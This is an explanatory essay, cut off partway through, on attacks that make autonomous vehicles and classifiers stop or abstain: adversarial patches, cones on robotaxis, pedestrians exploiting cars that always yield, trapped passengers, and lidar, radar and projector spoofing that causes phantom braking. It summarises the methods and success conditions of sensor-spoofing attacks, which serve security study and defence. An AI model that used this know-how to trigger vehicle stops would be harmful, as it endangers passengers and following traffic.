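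Learned driving software can still stop needlessly. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes printed patches that stopped all three camera-based driving programs tested in a simulator. Patches designed to steer the cars out of their lanes mostly failed. Two of the programs have a rule that overrides the model's steering when it points too far from the GPS route, and for one of them the steering attack worked only after the researchers switched the rule off. The stopping patches probably worked better because a program can check a turn against the GPS route, but the route doesn't show whether the road ahead is clear.

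This attack is harder to carry out than the one with boxes, because the adversary needs the model's internal parameters to compute the patch. The programs date from 2021 and 2022, and the researchers knew of no real vehicle that used them. The patches push the model's output directly towards braking or standing still, so the model may not be reacting to an apparent danger, in which case the stop is not really a fallback.

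Other recent attacks on learned planners are meant to cause collisions. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, studied planners that score a set of candidate paths and follow the best one. By slightly altering the input, they made the planners choose unsafe paths, with collision rates of up to 50%. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned planners against hostile vehicles. One of them, Flow Planner, failed 58% of the time in one group of scenarios, always by hitting an attacker that had braked.

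Those planners were not cautious enough, but needless stops could still happen elsewhere. Bouzidi and colleagues' method could in principle favour a path on which the vehicle stands still. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* also mentions that learned planners tend to copy the previous action of the human driver they learned from. Such a planner might stay stopped simply because it had already stopped, though this is untested speculation.

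### Cones on bonnets in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, anonymous activists began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. The activists belonged to Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposes the dominance of cars and promotes walking, cycling and public transport. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), a car with a cone on it flashed its side lights and stood still, and the activists expected it to stay there until someone removed the cone.

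The campaign targeted a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission on whether the two companies could expand their paid services across the city. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, describes the video that launched the "Week of Cone". In it, the group said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and told viewers to find a cone, check that the car was empty and place the cone gently on the bonnet. An organiser told KQED that the group also thought it was funny that a common cone could disable a machine that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

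Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, followed four members on bicycles for an evening as they stopped three cars. On their best night that week, they had stopped about ten, sometimes catching the same car twice. None of these reports gives measurements of how long the cars stayed stuck, but in the activists' experience, company staff could arrive within ten minutes.

Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet, and a rough calculation supports this. KQED reports that Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time and Cruise had 300 at night. If ten of those 400 cars each lost ten minutes during a 90-minute outing by the activists, the companies lost about 0.3% of their combined service time. The campaign had a larger effect through publicity. One of the activists' posts drew about 4.6 million views, and about 35 media outlets asked for interviews.

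It is still unclear why the cones worked. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. A Waymo spokesperson said this was incorrect but gave no other explanation. Neither company answered when reporters for the KQED story asked why cones disable the cars. A cone on the bonnet might register as an obstacle directly ahead, block a sensor's view, or trigger a rule against driving while somebody is tampering with the car.

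Whether the robotaxi was wrong to stop depends on the cause. Under the planning invariant, stopping for a cone on the bonnet would not be a mistake, because the cone is not lying harmlessly off the road. A human driver wouldn't set off with a cone there either, but would get out and remove it. The robotaxi may have been right to stop. If so, the fault was that it had no quick way to recover.

### Whether the protest was an attack

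The activists stopped the cars to take them out of service, so this was technically an attack on availability. They saw it as a limited protest against cars that were already causing obstructions. According to Taylor, San Francisco's fire chief had counted 66 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022, including some in which cars blocked fire engines or ran over hoses. Manissa Maharawal, a researcher at American University who has studied protests against the city's technology companies, told KQED that residents have little say when companies test products there.

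Under its own rules, the group tried not to immobilise cars that were carrying passengers, at bus stops or in the middle of junctions, and it did not take cones that were marking hazards. Members told Mission Local that they wanted to be provocative without being disruptive.

Waymo called the coning vandalism that encouraged unsafe behaviour on the roads, and said it would report interference to the police. Cruise said obstructing its cars risked congestion for residents and interfered with free rides for late-night workers and food deliveries to people in need. The city's transport agency shared the activists' worry about disabled robotaxis, so it refused to endorse anything that would disable more of them.

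The agency's objection is hard to answer, because a coned car in the middle of a street obstructs traffic in the way the activists complained about. The rules reduced the harm, but the group did not always follow them and once tried to cone a Waymo car with a passenger inside. In the video, the group also invited strangers to join in, and those strangers might have been less careful.

Whether the protest was justified depends on how much disruption people should accept for the sake of a public argument. Its legality was uncertain, which is why the members insisted on anonymity. Engineers have to deal with the weakness either way, because the next person with a cone may want to trap a passenger or block an ambulance. Concessions to the protesters would not have removed the weakness. The commission approved round-the-clock service by three votes to one, and the coning continued.

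### Cones since 2023

The incidents in Denver show that cones could still trap robotaxis in 2026, although the man there set them around the cars rather than on the bonnets. Waymo got into more trouble that year for the opposite error. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the company recalled the software of 3,871 robotaxis after 13 cases in which its cars drove into closed motorway roadworks. Seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars passed between cones into lanes under repair. The software had either failed to recognise the closure or prioritised avoiding other obstacles. Nobody was hurt.

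The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling their repeated entry into active work zones an immediate threat to public safety.

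Waymo's cars have stopped for cones that marked no hazard and have driven past cones that protected workers. Better recognition of genuine roadworks could reduce both errors, since a single cone on a bonnet or a ring of cones around one car does not look like a lane closure. An adversary with enough cones could still lay out a convincing fake closure.

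## People who exploit a vehicle that always yields

A person can stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, without a box or a cone. The car is right to stop, but because people know it will, anyone can exploit this to cross the road a few seconds sooner or to trap a passenger.

### The crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. A pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing together face a similar choice. Suppose that either one loses five seconds by waiting, and that a collision counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds for each. The pedestrian's result comes first in each pair.

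| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −5 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

If the car goes with probability $q$, stepping out costs the pedestrian $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ seconds on average, while waiting costs five. Waiting is better only when

$$q > \frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{200{,}000}.$$

Pedestrians wait for human drivers because a driver might be distracted or impatient and fail to yield, with some probability $q$. If a car is certain to yield, $q = 0$, so a pedestrian risks nothing by stepping out and has no reason to wait. The car loses five seconds each time, and if somebody new steps out every five seconds, it never moves.

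A player normally wins at chicken by convincing the other player that they won't swerve. Makers of driverless cars have convinced people that their cars will swerve, partly for legal reasons. According to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's, Volvo and Google said they would accept liability for any collision involving their vehicles, which gives designers a reason to avoid all contact with pedestrians.

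*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars. According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball taught, he concluded that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity, and that the resulting delays may discourage people from adopting the cars. He also saw a possible benefit, since this could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking. A car that yields to every pedestrian serves the goals of a city that wants people to cross freely.

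His prediction depends on pedestrians recognising which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that while human drivers share the roads, people may stay at the kerb because they can't be sure which cars are automated. This uncertainty protects today's robotaxis less, since their bulky sensors make them easy to recognise.

The table describes someone who wants to cross. A person who wants to hold the car in place benefits as long as it stays stopped, so they have no reason to move on after five seconds. A believable risk of being run over would probably deter most of them, but a car that always yields doesn't pose that risk.

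### A model with several moves

At a real crossing, each side watches the other and adjusts. Fox and colleagues proposed a model of this in 2018, called sequential chicken, and Soni and Fox tested it with a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026). The model divides both paths into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose to move one box (slow) or two (fast) towards the point where their paths cross. If both end up at or next to that point, each receives a penalty, measured in seconds.

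Let $V_t(c,p)$ be the value of the position at turn $t$ when the car is $c$ boxes away from that point and the pedestrian is $p$ boxes away. Then

$$V_t(c,p) = \text{solve}\begin{pmatrix} V_{t+1}(c-1,\,p-1) & V_{t+1}(c-1,\,p-2) \\ V_{t+1}(c-2,\,p-1) & V_{t+1}(c-2,\,p-2) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The four entries are the positions that can follow from the four combinations of speeds. "Solve" means working out what each player can expect from that two-by-two game when both choose their best reply to the other. Working backwards from the end gives the value of every position.

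In the solution, both players choose at random, and each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer. By the time they meet, one has almost certainly given way, but a small chance always remains that neither will, which gives the car a credible threat. Soni and Fox argue that a car needs some penalty like this to make progress among pedestrians, but that it need not be a collision. Coming uncomfortably close could also work if it happened more often, because people dislike having their personal space invaded.

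In Soni and Fox's experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. A passenger could stop the vehicle by releasing a switch. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments. The model fitted their behaviour best with a collision penalty of only three seconds, whereas Soni and Fox expect people to value a real collision at something like millions of seconds. The participants may have been avoiding closeness rather than injury, or trusting the passenger to stop the vehicle.

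The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are not many, but these participants behaved as the table predicts when a stop is guaranteed. For public roads, Soni and Fox cite a 2019 video analysis of automated vehicles by Madigan and colleagues as evidence that people quickly learn to push in front. Their own experiment had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields, so it can't be used to measure how much time the threat saves.

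### Passengers who cannot leave

In January 2026, a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo car carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The passengers called Waymo, which said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved far enough away, and the car drove off before the police arrived.

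Sherman Watson had a worse experience that May. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, a man held the front bumper of Watson's Waymo at about half past three in the morning, and he and another man took turns hitting the windscreen with what looked like sticks. Watson asked the support staff to move the car, but they refused because it was blocked. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds that the incident lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn.

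Stopping is meant to reduce danger, but here the danger came from outside the car and grew the longer the car stood still. The potential harm from stopping, which the stopping threshold has to account for, had risen from a short delay to a possible injury or death. That justifies backing away slowly if the road behind is clear, and it makes getting help quickly much more important. It does not by itself justify driving forward, because the car would almost certainly hit a man holding the bumper.

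Some passengers have preferred the locked, motionless car. Griffith also describes five men on e-bikes who surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and demanded that he open the car. They left after about five minutes. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Waymo, which provided 15 million trips in 2025, called Fulop's case a rare occurrence, but passengers can't tell during an attack whether the windows will hold.

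### Penalties, laws and barriers

A horn is the simplest small penalty. Going by the table, it would deter a pedestrian only if the blast bothered them more than a five-second wait, even if the car always sounded it. It would also startle people who are slow to cross or have the right of way, and wake people living nearby. Driving closer to people, as Soni and Fox suggest, is harder to defend, because it works by making them uncomfortable and leaves less room for error.

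Recording people works only if it leads to consequences. Sorman-Nilsson found the cameras reassuring, but Waymo refused to give Watson the footage of the attack on him, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Cameras that film every passer-by to identify a few attackers also intrude on everyone else's privacy.

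The man in Denver who traps Waymo cars with cones also throws eggs at them. Police have photos and video of him, Stumpf reports. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* says that Waymo wanted charges in seven of about 30 incidents, but prosecutors called it a civil matter because there was no damage. Prosecutors were later collecting evidence of possible damage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. In San Francisco, where cars were damaged, prosecutors charged a man over four Waymo incidents in 2025. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that he was already on release in other cases, one of which involved a Waymo, so if the allegations are true, that earlier case had not deterred him.

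A law against obstructing driverless cars would avoid the argument about damage. Michieli and Badia (2018) suggest in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that cities could need new traffic rules for these encounters. But a person who steps out to delay a car looks much like one who misjudged a gap, and a broad law would punish both. It could also be used against peaceful protesters, and it would burden pedestrians with a problem that the cars created.

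Fences and separate lanes would keep most people out of the cars' way without threatening anyone. But they are expensive and force people to walk further to cross their own street. A robotaxi also has to pick up passengers at the kerb, where anyone can stand in front of it. Motorways already keep pedestrians out, but road workers and police officers still have to be on them.

### What more assertive driving can change

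The remaining reply is to make the car less willing to yield. If this means a real chance of hitting somebody, the company has decided in advance to risk a person's life to save its passengers time. That person may be a child who knows nothing about the threat. Soni and Fox note that when one player in sequential chicken is stronger, as a car is, the solution makes that player less likely to yield. This is uncomfortable because the car would gain priority from the other party having more to lose.

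Escaping an attacker is a better reason for a car not to yield than saving time. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) raises the question of whether Fulop's car should have tried to get away at the risk of hitting the attacker or a bystander. A taxi driver who fears for a passenger's life can drive off and defend the decision in court later. A company would have to write the rule in advance for its whole fleet. Anyone who could then make a car mistake a harmless crowd for an attack could make it drive at people.

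Waymo has made its cars more assertive, but in a much milder sense. In Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's Chris Ludwick says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. They now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. A pedestrian told Bindley that one accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. These changes save time around obstacles and after people have crossed, but they don't make the car a threat to someone who stays in front of it. Fulop and Watson were both trapped after the article appeared.

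### Which failures come from assertiveness

In the clearest case, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. Drivers must stay stopped while a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, attributes the error to a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses. After an update in August 2025, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car as blocking the bus, and the car moved. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. Waymo changed the software that November, but *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times reports that most of the violations examined in a later federal inquiry happened after the fix.

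When a Waymo tried to pass the highway patrol in November 2026, an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Assertive driving may also have played a part here, since a car built to get round slow obstacles could make this mistake. But Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, blames the software's difficulty interpreting an unfamiliar situation, and Waymo has not published a cause that would settle the question.

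California banned Waymo from motorways on 11 November, mainly because its cars had entered closed lanes. That is mostly a different problem from pushing past people who expect the car to yield. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the entries before its June recall to errors in recognising roadworks and ranking hazards. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo has also suspended motorway service in other states.

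Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers closed motorway lanes, for which the company had no finished remedy when it announced the recall. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the collision behind it. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. As at the school buses, the car moved off too early, but here it apparently did so because it didn't keep following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

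NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that slowed for deep water on faster roads but did not always stop. The recall was unrelated to how assertively the cars behave towards people.

There is no sign that more assertive driving has made Waymo's cars crash more often overall. The Los Angeles Times found that their crash rate per million miles was falling. An insurance industry study, reported in Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in four cities. Neither comparison isolates the effect of assertiveness, and Waymo made many other software changes over the same period.

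## Phantom obstacles and spoofed sensors that trigger emergency braking

An attacker can make a car's sensor report an obstacle that doesn't exist, called a phantom, so no box, cone or person has to be in the car's path. A moving car may brake hard in response, which endangers whoever is behind it.

### How each sensor reports an obstacle

A camera sends images to an object detector, a program trained on pictures of real people, vehicles and signs to recognise them by their outlines, colours and other visible features. A picture of a pedestrian has most of the same features as a real pedestrian, and if the training data contained no projections labelled as fake, the detector never learned to tell them apart. An image on a road or a screen can therefore be enough to create a camera phantom.

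Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their return. If an echo arrives after time $t$ and light travels at speed $c$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

A lidar pulse takes about 33 billionths of a second to reach an obstacle five metres ahead and bounce back. Pulses fired in many directions build up a cloud of points, each recording a position and the strength of the reflection, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. A false laser pulse that reaches the sensor at the right moment adds a point where there is no object.

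A few false LiDAR points aren't enough to create a phantom obstacle, because they have to get through every step of the vehicle's perception system. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes these steps in Baidu's Apollo. Apollo discards points outside the road and sorts the rest into a grid. A neural network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo groups the cells that score above 0.5 and keeps each group whose average confidence exceeds 0.1. It draws a box around each remaining group and tracks it from one scan to the next.

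Many car radars transmit radio waves that steadily rise in frequency. The difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and its echo gives an object's distance, and a further shift gives its speed. A transmitter that imitates such an echo can make the radar detect a phantom object at a chosen distance and speed.

### Why the brakes act on brief evidence

A car travelling at 60 km/h covers almost 17 metres a second and needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. If a child steps out 25 metres ahead, the car must start braking within five metres, or 0.3 seconds. A system that waited half a second for better evidence would hit the child. The system therefore has to decide before it can collect much evidence, in addition to having a low threshold for stopping.

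Adding a phantom is easier than hiding a real object. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that a false object may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans, while an attacker who wants a car to hit something has to keep the object hidden over several consecutive scans. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, sets somewhat stricter conditions for a phantom. In its analysis, a false lidar object leads to braking if it appears close to the car and persists for a moderate time, and if lidar dominates when the software combines its sensors.

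### Images that made a Tesla brake

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reported tests on two commercial driver-assistance systems, Tesla's autopilot in a Model X and the Mobileye 630. Both treated projected images as real. The Mobileye gave false notifications, and the Tesla braked.

For the pedestrian test, the team projected a picture of a person onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). The car slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h), a mild reaction at low speed.

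The team also measured how long an image has to last by projecting stop signs onto a white screen two metres in front of the car for between 41 milliseconds and one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, and some shorter ones. The team reports that the car also stopped for a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard, which a human driver could easily miss.

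*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the billboard tests. The researchers added a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. A Tesla on autopilot recognised the sign and stopped in the road. The television stood in for a hacked billboard, but a real billboard would be off to the side, so the test doesn't show how reliably a passing car would react to one.

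The car braked for the projected pedestrian even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance. A projection has no depth, so those sensors should have detected nothing where the camera detected a person. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, though they had no access to Tesla's reasons. The stop sign is a weaker test of disagreement between sensors, because it was shown on a television, which is a solid object, and radar cannot detect what is on a screen.

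These results are old, and Tesla's hardware and software have changed since. In mid-2021, the company switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a report by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A car without radar might react differently to a projected pedestrian, but it would have no radar readings to check against the camera's. A more recent projector study, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), used fake lane markings, which are more relevant to steering than to emergency braking.

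### False lidar points, from the laboratory to a test road

Before 2019, researchers had shown that they could add false points to a lidar's output, but it was unclear whether a car would detect those points as an obstacle and brake. Cao and colleagues first reproduced the existing attack on a Velodyne lidar and tried various false shapes, including a wall. Apollo detected no obstacle for any of them.

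This was probably because the false points covered a horizontal angle of only 8 degrees. At five metres, where the researchers wanted the phantom to appear, 8 degrees spans about 70 centimetres, much less than the width of a car. They therefore stopped imitating a whole obstacle and searched for arrangements of points that the neural network would mistake for one. Standard optimisation succeeded about 30% of the time. Combining it with sampling from many starting positions raised the success rate to about 75%. The search required full knowledge of the network, which an attacker might get by reverse engineering the software.

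The researchers then applied the attack to recorded driving data in Apollo's simulator. In one scenario, a phantom made a moving car brake suddenly. In another, it kept a car that was waiting at a red light from moving off. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that the emergency stop took the car from 43 km/h to zero in one second, a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres don't usually achieve that on a dry road, so the simulation is good evidence that Apollo would decide to brake, but probably not of how quickly a real car would stop. The researchers attacked only the lidar processing, so the test doesn't show whether a camera would have ruled out the phantom.

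The next difficulty was hitting a moving target. According to Sato and colleagues, earlier physical tests on lidars had been run at 5 km/h or less, and none had involved a vehicle controlled by driving software. Their system could aim at a car's lidar from 110 metres away. On a private test road, they made a false wall appear in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. When the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, the lidar recorded an average of about 1,000 false points.

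Sato and colleagues conclude that hard braking would be inevitable, but a human was driving, so no software acted on those points. In a second test, Autoware drove a small vehicle at 15 km/h, the highest speed they could test on that road. It stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. Autoware detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without using a camera, radar, or the neural network that had rejected the first phantoms in the 2019 study.

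| Test | Where | What happened | Other sensors that could have disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues, projected pedestrian | Closed road, real car | Slowed from 29 to 23 km/h | Radar and ultrasonic |
| Nassi and colleagues, stop sign on a screen | Campus road, real car | Stopped | Radar and ultrasonic, but neither can read a sign |
| Cao and colleagues, false lidar points | Simulation with recorded driving data | Emergency stop | None tested |
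| Sato and colleagues, false wall at 60 km/h | Private test road, human driver | Lidar recorded the wall, no automatic braking | None tested |
| Sato and colleagues, false wall at 15 km/h | Private test road, Autoware driving | Stopped until the attack ended | None used |

### Newer lidars and other ways in

The lidars in these tests fire their pulses in a fixed sequence, and the attacker has to know the sequence to place false points accurately. Many newer lidars vary the timing at random. Sato and colleagues say this can defeat the false wall, although manufacturers added it to stop lidars from interfering with each other.

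Newer lidars are less well protected against attacks that hide objects. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the researchers kept a pedestrian hidden from one newer model at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. They flooded the lidar with rapid pulses, which doesn't require knowing the firing sequence. Some models also check whether a returning pulse is their own. Against one of those, a modified attack worked every time beyond 50 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres.

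Hiding a pedestrian is evasion, not a forced fallback. But the flood leaves a distinctive random pattern that Sato and colleagues think a car could detect fairly easily, and they recommend that the car then take a precaution such as slowing down. This is sensible, but it means an attacker who can't place a false wall in front of a newer lidar could trigger the precaution by scrambling part of the lidar's view. In a stationary test on one model, the researchers could keep the flood going for more than 100 seconds. As with the covered camera, slowing down would be correct if the car couldn't see well enough without that lidar.

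A mirror can also create a lidar phantom without sending any signal. The lidar's software places each point as if the pulse had traveled in a straight line, so a pulse that bounces off a mirror, hits an object elsewhere and returns the same way produces a point behind the mirror. Randomizing the pulse timing should not prevent this, because the returning pulse is the lidar's own. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors both to add objects and to hide them. In a driving simulator, the effects disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic interference, which can enter the lidar's receiving circuit, the sensors that monitor the device and the parts that steer its beam. These attacks target the lidar itself, and a car's response would depend on how its software handles the bad data or a reported fault.

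*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reviews radar attacks that falsify an object's distance, including one that used inexpensive hardware, and another attack that falsifies both distance and speed. Another group proposed five scenarios for using false radar signals against cars, including emergency braking, which the review says such signals could trigger. This is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration in which a vehicle stopped.

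### Why a sudden stop is different

A robotaxi trapped by cones is out of service for as long as it stays there, whereas most of the danger from a sudden stop at speed comes from the traffic behind and is over within seconds.

Suppose that two cars travel at speed $v$. The first brakes to a halt with deceleration $a$. The driver behind reacts after time $t$ and brakes less hard, with deceleration $b$. To avoid a collision, the second car needs a gap of at least

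$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{a}\right).$$

The first term is the distance the second car covers before its driver brakes, and the second is the extra distance it needs because it brakes less hard. At 108 km/h (30 metres a second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and decelerations of 8 and 6 metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 64 metres. A driver following two seconds behind has only 60 metres, so the second car hits the first at about 24 km/h, between five and six seconds after the first began to brake.

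Restarting the first car quickly would not help, and a remote operator could hardly answer a call in that time. In the earlier formula for leverage, the defender's loss grows steadily with recovery time, but here most of the loss can occur before recovery begins. An attacker therefore needs only one well-timed phantom to cause a crash, but has to maintain or repeat the phantom to keep a car out of service.

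A smaller drop in speed is much less dangerous. If the first car slows by 24 km/h and carries on, and the second does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by only about 10 metres. Most of a two-second gap at motorway speed remains, although a driver following too closely could still hit the car in front.

### What accidental phantom braking has done

Cars sometimes brake for obstacles that aren't there even without an attacker, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA investigated it in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars and closed the case in June 2026. It counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop.

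NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard to be low. This fits the calculation above, since a partial slowdown closes only part of the gap. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 aimed at the problem, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. The case concerned cruise control and related features, which are separate from automatic emergency braking.

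Reports about emergency braking itself are more worrying. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Honda CR-V and Accord cars after 278 complaints of needless braking and six alleged crashes. It had received 1,294 complaints by the time it upgraded the case. From these and other reports, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA24002* lists both the camera and the radar among the components involved, so owners reported false braking in cars with two kinds of sensor, but the listing doesn't show whether the sensors disagreed.

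NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers two other Honda models, with three alleged crashes and eight injuries among an estimated 295,125 vehicles. The agency was still investigating these reports, so the figures don't prove that false braking caused each crash, but they suggest that needless emergency braking is more than an inconvenience.

Heavy trucks take longer to stop than cars, and one that brakes for no reason is a large obstacle. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, in the US trucking magazine Land Line, describes a 2023 investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks. NHTSA had reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that some trucks came to a complete stop in their lane and that the investigation was still active in November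 2026.

The Paccar recall shows that a small fault can cause unnecessary braking. A software error made the radar in some Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks operate as if it were mounted further to the left than it was. The radar could then mistake slow or stationary objects in the left lane for vehicles in the truck's path, which made the truck brake. Land Line reports eight complaints and no injuries.

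Turning off emergency braking would prevent the false stops but also remove the protection. NHTSA's administrator told Land Line that the technology is standard on almost all new light vehicles and "prevents countless crashes". The agency has nevertheless delayed stricter performance requirements for most new cars from 2029 to 2031, because the technology has progressed less than it expected. Researchers can learn from accidental braking how a false stop affects following traffic, but not how often an attacker would succeed or how much worse the harm would be if the attacker chose a crowded motorway on a wet evening.

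### Whether anyone has done this in traffic

No attack like this appears to have been documented in ordinary traffic. None of the experiments above took place in open traffic, and the regulator has not attributed any braking incident to an attacker. Attacks could still have happened, because investigators were looking for vehicle defects, a projected image leaves no physical evidence at the scene, and a few deliberate incidents could easily go unnoticed among 25,900 complaints about Teslas.

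A sustained campaign would be harder to miss, because many cars would brake at the same place for no visible reason, and a robotaxi company could compare their recordings. The lack of documented cases is therefore some evidence that such attacks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that they wouldn't work, since people may have had easier ways to stop a robotaxi in a city street or cause a crash, such as placing a cone or throwing a rock.

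Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their equipment is expensive, but argue that an attacker might use it to discredit driverless cars in particular. Projecting an image takes equipment worth a few hundred dollars, according to Nassi and colleagues, so cost is less of an obstacle. Projection attacks are probably rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, and that could change.

The experiments don't show that a current robotaxi would brake. Its lidars may vary their timing, its other sensors may contradict the phantom, and its software may include a detector trained to reject projections. Sato and colleagues warned companies that build highly automated cars before publishing, and acknowledged that those companies may have their own defences. They still saw no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road. A more decisive test would present a phantom to a current robotaxi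 driving at 60 km/h or more on a closed track, using its own software and with all its sensors working.

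## Inputs crafted to make a classifier abstain

Many classifiers give no answer when their confidence is low, so an adversary can take one out of service by altering its inputs until its confidence drops. A phantom obstacle makes a car detect a danger that isn't there, but this attack only needs to create uncertainty. The classifier's best guess may still be right, but the system discards it and passes the case to a person or a slower method.

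### When a classifier should abstain

A selective classifier can abstain. It gives each input a label and a confidence score, and answers only if the score exceeds a threshold. The score is usually the largest output of softmax, a function that converts the classifier's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. This score doesn't always match how often the classifier is right, even though it looks like a probability.

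Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the classifier answers input $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

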